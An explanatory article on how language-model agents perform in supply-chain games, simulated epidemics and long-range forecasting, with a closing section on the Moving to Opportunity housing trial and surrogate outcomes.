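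*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) ran the beer game with DeepSeek and GPT models and found that, like people, the models gave too little weight to goods they had ordered but not yet received. Putting one stronger model in an upstream firm lowered that firm's costs but raised the cost of the whole chain. The stronger model responded more cleverly to the orders it saw, but those orders were already a distorted picture of demand. A ministry that gives a better assistant to one department could have the same problem.

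### Thirty runs of one game

Averages don't show how much the agents' results varied. Long and colleagues ran each team through the same 25-week game 30 times, with identical instructions and customers. The last column below gives the standard deviation of the cost, a measure of its spread, as a percentage of the average.

| Team | Average cost | Worst of 30 runs | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
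| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending limit | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B after extra training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. In any given week of the game, the retailer's orders barely varied between runs, while the factory's varied a lot. Each firm's orders also varied more as the weeks went by, because an agent that orders two more cases in one run than in another has a different amount of stock a month later and so faces a different decision. Long and colleagues call this growth in variation, both from retailer to factory and over time, the "agent bullwhip".

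They separate it from the ordinary bullwhip effect by splitting the variance of a firm's orders into two parts:

total variance = variance caused by demand + average variance when demand is fixed.

Better forecasts and shared sales figures mainly reduce the first part. The second part comes from the agents. To isolate it, the researchers ran the game with customers who bought exactly four cases every week, which made the first part zero. The orders still spread out, and the spread was again widest upstream and late in the game.

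Jiang and colleagues describe their agents as steadier than people, but they measured how much orders swung within a game, while Long and colleagues compared repeated runs of the same game. A few extreme players also greatly raised the human averages in Jiang's comparison. The median variance was 19 for the weaker DeepSeek agents and 20 for one of the human groups, but the averages were 39 and 8,434.

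### Why voting did not help

A common way to reduce randomness in a model's answers is to ask the same question many times and use the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this for every order, first with 10 answers and then with 100. The runs still differed widely, and some orders were still extreme.

They offer two explanations. The first is that the model has no sound policy for managing stock, so a hundred answers repeat the same errors, such as overreacting to unfilled orders or ignoring beer already on its way. This explains bad orders better than it explains differences between runs, since a model that always made the same mistake would produce the same game every time. The second, which does explain those differences, is that voting shrinks them without removing them, and the supply chain then magnifies what is left. In the doubling calculation above, a lasting difference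 of one case in the retailer's orders becomes eight cases at the factory.

The two explanations are consistent if the model's mistake is to overreact, because a player who overreacts turns small differences into large ones. The remedy would then be to change how the model responds to a shortage, or to limit the size of its response.

### Extra training and spending limits

Long and colleagues did the first with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat decisions that led to good results. The model played several games at a time, in which customer demand varied randomly. For each order, the researchers added up the costs from that week to the end of the game and compared the total with the same firm's total from the same week in the other games. They then adjusted the model to favour orders that were followed by lower costs. An order placed in week 8 is therefore judged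 partly by what happens in week 12, when the beer arrives.

Qwen-3 4B's average cost in the game fell by 40% after training, and its worst run after training cost less than its average run before. The model trained on random demand and was tested on the usual step from four to eight cases, so the improvement carried over to a pattern of demand it had not trained on. The delays and the structure of the supply chain were the same in training and in the test.

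Long and colleagues' main results come from scoring each order by the later costs of the firm that placed it. They present this as learning from the cost of the whole chain, but they scored orders by that total only in another version. In the main version, one shared model learned from all four firms' experience. When the researchers instead trained a separate model for each firm on its own costs, the four models together did worse than with no training. So learning all four jobs seems to have mattered more than being scored on the whole chain's cost.

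A much simpler method, a spending limit, stopped agents from spending more than an amount based on twice the total customer demand. It cut the spread about as much as training did, though costs stayed higher. A limit like this blocks the worst panic orders but doesn't teach the agent anything about deliveries. The researchers could set it well because they knew how much customers would buy. A real firm would have to guess, and too tight a limit could stop it from responding to a real rise in demand.

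### A calibrated warning that raised costs

The agents in these experiments had no forecast of trouble. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, November 2026) added one and used more recent models. In this version of the game, each period is a day, and the distributor is an importer who receives goods through a port. On day 11, all four firms learn that a typhoon has a 50% chance of closing the port for three days, starting on day 17. On day 15, an update raises the chance to 70% or lowers it to 30%. The researchers built the simulation to match these probabilities, so they are perfectly calibrated.

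Goods take four days to arrive, so the importer can prepare only on days 11 and 12. It would lose 12 units in a three-day closure, so at a 50% chance of closure the expected loss is six units. Joo and colleagues tested simple rules that added different amounts of stock. The best rule added stock equal to half the expected loss, and only at the importer. Thanks to the warning, this rule lowered the chain's expected cost by about 1%.

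The warning raised the average cost for all four language models. The extra orders in the table are from runs in which the update raised the risk to 70%, and they are multiples of the amount set by a rule that covers the whole expected loss.

| Model | Cost in normal weather, against the simple rule | Extra orders after the warning | Effect of the warning on expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 4% higher | 0.9 times | 3% higher |
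| GPT-6.2 Sol | 16% higher | 1.8 times | 4% higher |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% higher | 3.3 times | 7% higher |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 77% higher | 2.4 times | 16% higher |

The effects for Terra and Sol could be due to chance, since the models faced only ten different demand sequences. Opus and Sonnet did worse with the warning on all ten. Even when the port did close, the warning didn't help any model on average. In most teams, retailers and wholesalers also stocked up, although their goods didn't come directly through the port. This could pull stock away from the importer, who needed it most.

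Accounting for goods on order mattered again. Terra's agents took 69 to 90% of these goods into account, far more than Sterman's players did. Sonnet's importer counted only 27%, and its retailer and factory ordered more when more goods were already on the way. The agents had the information they needed, because the prompt included the amount on order every day. Joo and colleagues ran all the models with little time to reason and one wording of the instructions, so other settings might give better results.

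If an assistant accurately tells a port city "there is a 50% chance of closure", firms that respond like these agents would be worse off for hearing it. Good advice also includes how much to prepare, who should do it, and the deadline for placing orders.

### Asking more than once

The mayor who was told "about 70%" on rent control saw only one of many answers the assistant could have given. It might say 68% or 45% if asked again in a new conversation. A single reply doesn't show the mayor how much the answers vary, and an evaluator who asks each test question only once has the same problem. If one answer in 20 is badly wrong, a single try has a 5% chance of revealing the problem. Thirty tries have a 79% chance, and it takes about 60 to reach 95%. *MANGO Arena* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents in a disrupted supply chain, draws on earlier calls for evaluations to report this kind of statistical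 uncertainty.

For a single forecast, asking repeatedly can also improve the answer. Suppose an assistant says 50% half the time and 90% the other half, and the event happens. The two answers have Brier scores of 0.25 and 0.01, or 0.13 on average. Their average, 70%, scores 0.09. The difference of 0.04 is exactly the variance of the answers, and this holds in general:

average score of the answers = score of the average answer + variance of the answers.

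Averaging removes the last term but doesn't reduce the first, so if an assistant's answers centre on the wrong number, their average will be wrong too. Agreement among the answers doesn't mean they are right, because a model can consistently repeat the same mistake.

Voting failed in the beer game because each order changed the situation for the next one. Some policy decisions also affect later ones. In the nursing example, the ministry decides every year how many training places to open. A slightly different answer in year 1 changes the number of students in year 2, and therefore the question the ministry asks that year. An evaluator would need to repeat the whole sequence of years, because thirty answers to the first year's question would show only the smallest part of the variation in the advice.

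A score in the beer game is doubtful evidence of how well an AI advises on policy. In *EnterpriseBench*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested nine ways of organising AI agents on business questions and on the beer game, where the agent played the retailer. Good results on the questions did not reliably carry over to the game. The ranking of the methods within the game also depended on the underlying model. Having several agents discuss each decision gave the lowest cost of the nine methods with DeepSeek-V3 and the highest with GPT-4.1. If skill carries over this poorly between two business tests, a low cost in the beer game is weak evidence of good advice on rents.

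A bad result is probably more informative than a good one. An agent that overlooks goods on order when it is shown the figure may well overlook homes under construction when nobody mentions them. This inference is uncertain, though, because advising differs from placing orders. A good advisor could recommend a fixed rule for setting the weekly orders, which would avoid the run-to-run variation.

The training is the hardest part to carry over to policy questions. It worked because the game's rules are known, a simulated 25 weeks pass quickly, and everyone agrees that a lower total cost is better. To train an assistant on rent control this way, someone would have to specify how landlords respond to a cap and how much weight future tenants get relative to present ones. The assistant would then learn whatever those assumptions imply. An assistant trained on Forrester's model of a city would learn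 to oppose cheap housing, and would probably give the same answer in all thirty runs.

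## Epidemics: forecasting growth that later reverses

Players in the beer game struggled with delays even though customer demand changed only once. A health official in an epidemic faces similar delays, while cases can double in days and later collapse. New restrictions seem to do nothing at first because people who caught the disease earlier are still falling ill. An assistant advising the official has to judge when the growth will stop. Researchers have tested language models on this task in simulations and on records of past epidemics.

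### Three equations

The simplest standard model of an epidemic is the SIR model, which divides a population of *N* people into three stocks. *S* people are susceptible, meaning that they can still catch the disease, *I* are infected, and *R* have recovered and are immune. Each day the stocks change as follows:

change in *S* = −*β* × *S* × *I* / *N*

change in *I* = *β* × *S* × *I* / *N* − *γ* × *I*

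change in *R* = *γ* × *I*

The number *β* is how many people an infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. The number *γ* is the share of infected people who recover each day.

Suppose a city of one million has 10 infected people, with a *β* of 0.3 and a *γ* of 0.1. At first nearly everyone is susceptible, so *S*/*N* is almost 1 and the number of infected people grows by 0.3 − 0.1 = 20% a day. This growth is exponential because each day's increase is proportional to the number already infected. After 30 days, about 2,400 people are infected. If growth continued at this rate until day 90, 134 million people would be infected in a city of one million.

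The growth ends because every infection uses up a susceptible person. The number of infected people rises only while *β* × *S*/*N* is greater than *γ*, which here means while more than a third of the city is still susceptible. It peaks at about 310,000 around day 65. If the city reduced contacts enough to cut *β* from 0.3 to 0.09 before then, the number would fall immediately, because recoveries would outnumber new infections.

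Early case counts contain almost no evidence of either ending. By day 30 the growth rate has fallen from 20% to 19.9%, a change too small to detect in real data, and the date of a lockdown depends on politicians. The peak is a regime change, a point at which the pattern that produced past data stops holding. To anticipate it, a forecaster needs information beyond the case counts.

### An AI mayor

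In *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics*, Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan (2026) tested whether a model makes better decisions when someone explains this to it. They made GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, the mayor of a simulated city of one million. Each week for most of a year, the model saw the latest case figures and five earlier weeks from its memory. It forecast the next week's cases and chose how far to shut down businesses, from 0 to 100%. Its instructions were to keep the city open unless case numbers clearly justified restrictions.

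The simulated disease follows the SIR model with one extra stock, for people who have caught it but can't yet pass it on. An infectious person infects 0.2 people a day for ten days, or two in total, so the mayor has to halve transmission to stop the early growth. A full shutdown cuts transmission by 80%, so a 62.5% shutdown is just enough.

The researchers built two versions of the city. In the simpler one, only the mayor's restrictions slow the disease. In the other, residents also become cautious as cases rise and relax as cases fall. At 2,000 cases a day, their caution alone halves transmission.

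In each city, Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan ran four kinds of mayor ten times each. One was a single agent with basic instructions. Another was a single agent that also received a paragraph explaining that infections cause more infections, that the number of susceptible people falls, and that restrictions reduce future cases. The other two averaged the decisions of ten agents, with and without the paragraph. The table compares total cases over the year with those under the basic single agent.

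| Mayor | Only restrictions slow the disease | Residents also react |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with the paragraph | about a third fewer | about a third fewer |
| Ten agents averaged, no paragraph | about a third more | slightly more |
| Ten agents averaged, with the paragraph | about half as many | about a third fewer |

The basic mayor mostly reacted to last week's cases. The informed mayor, which was given the paragraph, acted earlier and more firmly. In the city with cautious residents, average transmission was about equally low under both mayors, but the informed mayor had far fewer cases, probably because of its better timing.

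According to Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan, averaging without the paragraph failed because one agent that lifted every restriction could spoil the group's decision. If nine agents choose a 70% shutdown and one chooses 0%, the average is 63%, barely enough to stop early growth. If two of the ten choose 0%, the average is 56%, and the epidemic grows. This can't be the whole explanation, since an agent deciding alone would open the entire city if it chose 0%. Inertia may also have contributed. The strongest predictor of each week's restrictions was the previous week's, so a weak response tended to persist. Averaging also didn't correct the misunderstanding the agents shared, just as voting didn't in the beer game.

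The gain from the explanatory paragraph probably overstates what a real mayor could expect. The paragraph described the simulation correctly, and for the simpler city it even included the fact that residents would ignore the disease unless the government acted. Real advisors disagree about such things. The mayor also received perfect case counts, and the study didn't score the economic cost of restrictions, so closing the city all year would have scored very well. The researchers tested only one small model, and a stronger one might not have needed the explanation.

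### Grading a range of outcomes

The AI mayor made forecasts only one week ahead. An official ordering vaccines or planning hospital wards needs forecasts of cases months ahead, possibly after the peak, and will want a range instead of a single number.

A common way to give a range is to state quantiles. The 90% quantile is the number that the outcome has a 90% chance of staying below, and the 50% quantile is the median. Pinball loss grades each quantile separately. For a 90% quantile *q* and an outcome *y*, the loss is

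0.1 × (*q* − *y*) if the outcome is lower than *q*, and

0.9 × (*y* − *q*) if it is higher.

For a 10% quantile the two weights change places, and for the median both are 0.5.

With these weights, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the quantile they believe. Raising the 90% quantile by one case adds 0.1 to the penalty if the outcome is lower and subtracts 0.9 if it is higher. When the outcome has a 90% chance of being lower, the expected increase and decrease are both 0.09, so the forecaster gains nothing by moving the number in either direction. The same weights also apply to hospital planning if lacking a bed is nine times as bad as having an idle one. In that case, the official should prepare enough beds for the 90% quantile of patients.

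Suppose two forecasters both give a 30% chance of more than 500 patients, and 200 arrive. Both have a Brier score of (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09. But the first put the 90% quantile at 1,000 and the second at 10,000, so their pinball losses are 0.1 × 800 = 80 and 0.1 × 9,800 = 980. An official who prepared 10,000 beds based on the second forecaster's 90% quantile would have 9,800 idle beds.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades the whole range. It takes the Brier score at every possible threshold and adds them up:

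CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − **1**[*z* ≥ *y*])² d*z*

Here *F*(*z*) is the stated probability that the outcome is at most *z*, and the second term is 1 when *z* is at least the actual outcome *y* and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. Suppose each forecaster's stated chance of exceeding a threshold falls in a straight line, from 30% at 500 patients to 10% at the 90% quantile. The range between those two points adds about 22 to the first forecaster's CRPS and 412 to the second's. Scoring only the stated chance of exceeding 500 patients would miss this difference.

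Epidemiologists commonly grade forecasts with a similar measure, the weighted interval score, which *EpiFlow* (2026) describes as the field's de facto standard. Tests of language models have relied more on yes-or-no questions.

### Forecasts for a simulated world

Testing long-range forecasts normally means a long wait. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) avoided this in the first version of *ForecastBench-Sim*, which uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations found cities, develop technology and fight wars. The computer plays all the civilizations. At turn 60, the researchers write a report on the game so far, and a language model forecasts quantities such as the number of cities a civilization will have at turn 240. The game then continues, and the researchers learn the answer within hours instead of years. The models answered questions about turn 60 itself almost perfectly, so they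 could read the reports.

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) used these games to compare 28 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6. Each model gave five quantiles (10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%) for each quantity. They ranked the models once by accuracy, measured by CRPS, and once by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many standard tests of AI ability. The correlation between two rankings is +1 if they match exactly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

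More capable models were generally more accurate when forecasting 30 turns ahead (a correlation of +0.67 between capability and accuracy) but less accurate when forecasting 210 turns ahead (−0.42). Researchers call this second pattern inverse scaling. The 210-turn correlation is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.72 to −0.02.

At the farthest horizon, the correlation was negative for four quantities that can collapse: treasury, territory, population and number of cities. It was positive for overall score and for technology, which civilizations can't lose. Treasury accounts for much of the negative result, and it fell by more than 40% from its peak in 91% of the games. The correlations for population and number of cities were only about −0.1. Without treasury, the combined correlation for the quantities that can collapse was −0.26, which could be due to chance.

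The grading method mattered as much as the horizon. On the game's yes-or-no questions, more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.45. For quantities that can collapse, Merrill and colleagues also converted the quantile forecasts into yes-or-no forecasts, using the implied probability of an above-median outcome. The correlation between capability and performance was +0.50 when these were graded by Brier score, but −0.51 when the original quantile forecasts were graded by CRPS.

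The two results are compatible because a Brier score cannot exceed 1, however far a forecast overshoots. More capable models were better at judging whether a treasury would be large, but they sometimes set its 90% quantile enormously high. A developer who trains a model only on yes-or-no questions could make its forecasts worse in this way without noticing.

### Accelerating growth

A strategy game is complex, so Merrill and colleagues looked for the cause in simpler data. They generated 50 epidemics with the SIR model. In each, a government intervention cut transmission by 30 to 70% at some point between day 70 and day 149. The models saw 60 days of unlabeled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. They also forecast series that grew in a straight line before dropping suddenly.

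More capable models did worse on the epidemics (a correlation of −0.62) and better on the straight lines (+0.61). The correlation was still positive (+0.70) when the straight line dropped permanently, so a crash alone doesn't produce inverse scaling. More capable models detected the accelerating growth more precisely and continued it further, so their upper quantiles were much too high when the epidemic turned. Extending a straight line too far leads to a much smaller error.

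Merrill and colleagues did not include a comparison series whose accelerating growth never breaks. They expected little from it, but it would have shown whether the more capable models gain anything by following growth that continues.

They also compared four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 to separate the effect of a model's size from other differences between companies' models. Two versions had 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and two had 405 billion. At each size, one was a base model, trained only to continue text, and the other was trained further to follow instructions.

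Larger model size and further training both made the long-range epidemic forecasts worse. Further training made the error at least ten times larger in 41% of the epidemics at the smaller size and 63% at the larger size. It never did so for straight-line growth forecast equally far ahead. For the large instruction-trained model, the average forecast error, measured by CRPS, was about 36 quadrillion daily infections even after the researchers left out the most extreme epidemics, although no simulated population had more than a million people.

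This comparison can't show which part of the further training hurt performance, because Meta has not released the intermediate versions. The models also had to continue a bare string of numbers, and people don't normally use instruction-trained models that way.

### Measles, house prices and hyperinflation

Merrill and colleagues then tested the models on real data, again without labels. The table gives the correlation between capability and accuracy. A negative number means more capable models did worse.

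| Data | How far ahead | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 cases in 60 countries | up to 210 days | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US metropolitan areas, from the end of 2005 | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |
| Measles in US states, 1928–1962 | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| The same measles data | 20 weeks | −0.41 |
| Recent US influenza seasons | pooled | +0.14 |

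The researchers chose the Covid-19, housing and hyperinflation series because they knew that the growth had reversed, so a forecaster who always predicted a reversal would have looked accurate. The series show that the problem occurs in real data, but not how often an official would meet it.

The measles data are a fairer test because the researchers did not choose seasons by how sharply they reversed. The data cover 1,339 state-seasons (one state's measles season in one year) from before the first vaccine. Each model received 12 weeks of rising cases and forecast the next 20. But the researchers left out very small outbreaks and used data from the complete season to start each forecast before the peak, which nobody could do during an outbreak. The result also depends on which models are included. Without three models from the French company Mistral, the correlation at 16 weeks weakens from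 −0.40 to −0.20, a correlation that could be due to chance.

Capable models did not do worse on influenza, which suggests that disease data in general did not cause their worse forecasts elsewhere. Merrill and colleagues attribute the difference to flu's smaller surges. A second set of older, more explosive flu epidemics gave +0.22, but only seven models took part, so this is weak evidence either way.

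### Usually too low, sometimes absurdly high

For measles, the models usually predicted too few cases, so the results above don't show that AI models usually exaggerate epidemics. At 16 weeks, only 21% of outcomes fell below the models' 90% quantiles, when 90% should have. More capable models came closer to 90%.

A forecaster can do better in most seasons and still have a worse average score. Suppose there are 1,000 cases in each of 100 seasons. A cautious forecaster always puts the 90% quantile at 800 and has a pinball loss of 180 each season. A bolder forecaster puts it at 1,200 in 99 seasons, for a loss of 20 each time, and at ten million in the remaining season, which raises its average loss to about 10,000.

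Something like this probably happened with measles. The three Mistral models averaged a CRPS of about 400 cases, while several others, including OpenAI's o4-mini, averaged more than 100,000. Merrill and colleagues write that high upper quantiles worsened scores in routine seasons, which they describe as the more common case. But if about four in five outcomes were above the 90% quantile, a minority of forecasts must have caused the high averages.

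The official might reasonably prefer the bolder forecaster and throw out any forecast of more patients than the city has inhabitants. That check would remove the worst errors in an epidemic, but not a forecast of 10,000 patients in a city that gets 200. It also wouldn't work for inflation, which has no such ceiling. The Llama experiment suggests that the problem can go beyond a few extreme forecasts, since further training made the larger model's error 34 times as large in the median epidemic.

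### Knowing about the reversal

A model can't identify an epidemic from a column of rising numbers alone, so Merrill and colleagues repeated the tests with more information.

A general warning that "the current trend may or may not continue" didn't help with Covid-19 or hyperinflation, where the correlations stayed at −0.60 and −0.50, though it helped somewhat with house prices. The warning is true of every trend, so it gives no reason to expect a reversal, whether it appears in a model's prompt or in an assistant's answer to an official.

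Naming the subject worked better, but the effect varied. Giving the country and starting date raised the correlation for Covid-19 from −0.49 to +0.39, so more capable models were again more accurate. The correlation for house prices went from clearly negative to slightly positive. For measles, saying only that the numbers described a communicable disease changed the correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08. For hyperinflation, naming the country and period made no difference.

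The Covid-19 improvement may come partly from training data about how Italy's first wave ended, since the models were told that the series began in Italy in early 2020. No such data would exist for a new disease, so the measles result, where the models got no place or date, is probably a better guide to a new epidemic.

The hyperinflation forecasts were poor even though the models could recall the crises. When the researchers asked four models directly what had happened in each country, the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers. In the other two, the question covered a period before the crisis began.

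While forecasting prices in Brazil from data for 1985 to 1989, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that "hyperinflation could also stabilize (currency reform), adding downside uncertainty", and then continued, "But following the trend". Its median forecasts were still about seven million times too high.

A possible reversal should change a forecast's numbers as well as its explanation. An official who read only the explanation might have thought the forecast was careful. Suppose a city has 1,000 new cases a week, and an assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that the epidemic will have started to decline by week ten. If it has, the assistant expects 200 to 1,000 weekly cases at that point. If it hasn't, the assistant expects 5,000 to 20,000. It treats every number within each range as equally likely.

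| Quantile | If the assistant follows the trend | If it includes the 60% chance of a turn |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,500 | 333 |
| 25% | 8,750 | 533 |
| 50% | 12,500 | 867 |
| 75% | 16,250 | 10,625 |
| 90% | 18,500 | 16,250 |

The first forecast could come with a paragraph about vaccines and lockdowns, but its numbers don't account for the possibility that these will bring cases down. An official can check this by comparing the forecast's 10% quantile with the current number of cases. If the quantile is higher, the forecast gives less than a 10% chance that cases will fall, regardless of the accompanying text.

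The second forecast also needs an explanation, because its median of 867 cases could reassure the official despite a 40% chance of at least 5,000. The assistant expects almost nothing in between, so it would be clearer to describe both possibilities and give the chance of each. The 60% chance of fewer cases would still be a judgment, and the official should be able to ask where it came from.

### Newer models

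Merrill and colleagues tested models weaker than today's best, and outside the strategy game they set most reasoning models to their lowest effort. More reasoning may not have changed the results much. When they repeated 300 of the measles forecasts with three strong models and extended reasoning, the errors at 16 and 20 weeks were almost the same. In the strategy game, the 11 models that reasoned by default showed slightly stronger inverse scaling (−0.56), but with so few models this could be chance.

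In November, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) published a larger version of *ForecastBench-Sim* in which, unlike in the earlier test, more capable models were better at forecasting quantities in the strategy game. The correlation was +0.59, and it was positive at every horizon. This version tested 24 models, including the more capable Claude Fable, and continued each game 1,000 times from the same turn to compare each forecast with the range of possible outcomes instead of a single one.

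The new games ended at turn 210, while the earlier ones ran to turn 270. The shorter horizon can't explain the change by itself, because the May study already found a correlation of −0.36 at turn 210. But the new test also dropped the questions about treasuries, where inverse scaling had been strongest, and included newer models. Nobody has yet separated the effects of these changes, so it is too early to say that better models have solved the problem.

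The November study also included simulated epidemics, and more capable models forecast those better too, with a correlation of +0.75. Forecasts of these epidemics were easier to keep within bounds than those in the May study, because the models were told that they were forecasting a disease in a region of 5,000 people, how easily it spread and how many had already caught it. In the fastest epidemic, 3,994 people had been infected before the forecast began, so at most 1,006 more could be. When the report described a vaccination campaign, the models took account of it, and all 23 models with complete answers did better than a forecast that ignored the vaccine.

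This is the more encouraging result, because an official is more likely to ask about a named disease in a known city than about an unlabelled column of numbers. But Lee and colleagues also found that information about an event didn't reliably improve a forecast. In the strategy game, they told the models a fact, such as that a civilization had lost three cities, and asked for a new probability. When the fact mattered, the models usually moved their forecasts in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. On average, the new forecasts were no more accurate than the old ones.

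The newer study also confirmed that forecasts are often too low. In the same 1,339 measles seasons, 82% of outcomes at 20 weeks were above the models' 75% quantiles, when at most 25% should have been. In a smaller set of seasons, telling the models that the data were about measles raised the figure from 86% to 92%. So a label that reduces extreme overestimates may worsen the more common underestimates. An instruction to "remember that epidemics end" could have the same effect, leaving a hospital that relied on the forecast without enough beds.

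Only seven of the 24 models beat a plain SIR forecast, which Lee and colleagues calculated from the information in the report. The comparison favours the SIR model because the simulated disease followed similar rules and nobody in the simulation changed their behaviour out of fear. Most of the models would still have done better by working through the three SIR equations than by answering directly. An assistant that can run code could do this in seconds, then show the official how the peak moves if *β* is a little higher or a lockdown comes two weeks later.

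The equations don't specify how people will behave, and a language model may be more useful for estimating that. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) uses a language model to estimate how much contact people of different ages have each week and an epidemic model to calculate the resulting cases, so the language model never has to extend the case curve itself. The paper's real-time forecasts covered the autumn wave of 2020 and looked four weeks ahead, so they don't show whether the combination would still work at 20 weeks.

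## Moving to Opportunity: a housing trial whose early results misled

Health officials can check an epidemic forecast within months, but it takes about twenty years to find out whether a childhood move changed what someone earns. In the 1990s the US government began an unusually good trial of this question, then evaluated it twice before the most important result, the effect on children's adult earnings, was available.

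### A lottery for housing vouchers

From 1994 to 1998, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) recruited 4,604 families for an experiment called Moving to Opportunity. The families lived in public or subsidised housing in Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York, in neighbourhoods where at least 40% of people were poor. Single mothers headed most of the families, and about three-quarters received welfare. An earlier programme in Chicago had seemed to improve jobs and schooling for families that moved, but it was not a true randomised trial, so those families might have done well anyway.

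A lottery divided the new families into three groups. One group received a voucher towards private rent and help finding a home. For the first year, they could use the voucher only in neighbourhoods with less than 10% poverty. Another group received an ordinary voucher without this restriction. The control group received no voucher but could stay in public housing.

About 47% of families offered the restricted voucher used it to move, compared with 63% of those offered the ordinary one. Control-group children who were under 13 at the lottery spent the rest of their childhood in neighbourhoods with an average poverty rate of 41%. Moving with the restricted voucher lowered that rate by 22 percentage points for children in the same age group.

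### Two evaluations

The interim evaluation, HUD's *Moving to Opportunity for Fair Housing Demonstration* (2003), came out five to nine years after the families joined. HUD's *Moving to Opportunity for Fair Housing Demonstration Program* summarises the final evaluation, which followed in 2011. Families that moved felt safer and liked their neighbourhoods more. Adults who moved with the restricted voucher had less psychological distress and lower rates of severe obesity and diabetes. But the evaluators found no significant effect on employment or earnings for "adults or grown children", and the children did no better on reading and maths tests.

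HUD concluded that policies based only on place "appear to do little" for the job prospects of people like the trial's volunteers, and that skills and education might matter more. The Russell Sage Foundation, which had ties to several of the evaluation's authors, described housing as "not sufficient alone".

The evaluators were right about the people they could observe. But the younger children were eight on average at the lottery, and an eight-year-old who joined in 1996 was only 20 when the final survey began in 2008. Anyone who had reached 24 by then had been about ten or older at the lottery.

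### The children who moved young

The economist Lawrence Katz, who co-wrote the final evaluation, later worked with two colleagues to link the families to federal tax records up to 2012 (Chetty, Hendren and Katz, 2016, *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*). The table gives the effect of the restricted voucher on yearly earnings at age 24 or older.

| Age at the lottery | Control group's earnings | Effect of the offer | Effect of moving |
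|---|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | $11,270 | +$1,624 | +$3,477 |
| 13 to 18 | $15,882 | −$967 | −$2,427 |

The last column is larger because only 48% of the younger children's families used the voucher. If an unused voucher has no effect, the whole average difference of $1,624 comes from the children who moved, which is $1,624 / 0.48, or about $3,400 for each of them. The economists' fuller calculation gives $3,477, a rise of 31%. The losses for older children could be due to chance, and so could the estimated loss of $734 for adults who moved.

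In Chetty and colleagues' model, the offer is worth $4,823 a year to a newborn and $364 less for each year of age, so about $1,900 to an eight-year-old and nothing at about 13. The newborn figure is an extrapolation, because the youngest children with earnings data were six at the lottery. One explanation for the decline is that moving disrupts a child's life, while the benefits build up with time in the new neighbourhood. The younger children had almost ten years there before they turned 18, and the older ones about three. The trial can't confirm this explanation, because it didn't randomise the age at which children moved.

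The result for younger children is more credible than most subgroup findings, which can arise by chance when a trial is split into enough groups. The economists expected the age pattern from a separate study of more than five million families, and a test that accounted for the many possible subgroups rejected the hypothesis that the vouchers had no effect on younger children. The size of the gain is less certain. Adjusting for differences in family background reduced the estimated effect of the offer from $1,624 to $1,299.

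Chetty and colleagues found no effect on children when they used only data up to 2008 and did not split the children by age. Later data made the gain detectable, but averaging the results for all the children could still have hidden it.

The results for young boys changed direction twice. One to three and a half years after the lottery, boys in the restricted-voucher group had fewer behaviour problems than the control group. As teenagers they did somewhat worse on measures of education and risky behaviour. As adults they earned an estimated $1,679 more a year, although the difference for boys alone could be due to chance.

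### Advice at five, ten and twenty years

Suppose a city had asked an advisor whether to copy the restricted voucher. The probabilities below are judgments about what the evidence supported at each point, though knowing the later result may have influenced them.

| Claim about families that move | After 5 years | After 10 to 15 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| They will feel safer | 90% | 95% | 95% |
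| Adults will earn at least 10% more | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| Children who move before 13 will earn more in their mid-twenties | 50% | 40% | 90% |

The advisor should have become steadily more confident about the adults, but not about the young children. Flat test scores and the boys' teenage troubles were reasons to lower the 50% a little. The adults' earnings were hardly a reason to lower it, because a parent who moves at 35, unlike the child, has already finished school.

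A good answer in 2011 would have been, "The vouchers improve safety and health but probably won't raise parents' pay. Nobody can know yet whether they raise the later earnings of children who moved before 13. Tax records should show this by about 2015." Saying that fifteen years of evidence showed that moving to a better neighbourhood does not raise children's earnings would have been out-of-scope confidence, because it applies a result for adults and older children to younger ones who had barely started work. HUD's summary came close to saying this. It sensibly limited its conclusion to people like the participants, but did not add that many of the participants' children were too young to have meaningful earnings.

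An advisor could also claim too much from the twenty-year results. Chetty and colleagues calculated that moving a child at about eight would add $302,000 to lifetime earnings, but they had observed earnings only up to the mid-twenties or so, and the children will not retire until the 2050s. The trial also moved too few families to affect rents or schools in their new neighbourhoods, but a national programme might.

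### Predicting a late effect from early ones

A city that can't wait twenty years has to rely on a surrogate outcome, an early measurement used to predict a late effect. Doctors testing a cancer drug, for example, may measure tumour size because deaths take longer to count. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several such measurements into one prediction.

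Their method needs a trial in which researchers have measured only early outcomes, and a second set of data in which they have both early and late outcomes for other people. From the second set, they estimate

*h*(*s*) = the average late outcome of people whose early outcomes were *s*.

This function is the surrogate index. They then use it to predict a late outcome for everyone in the trial, and compare the averages:

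estimated effect = average *h* in the treated group − average *h* in the untreated group.

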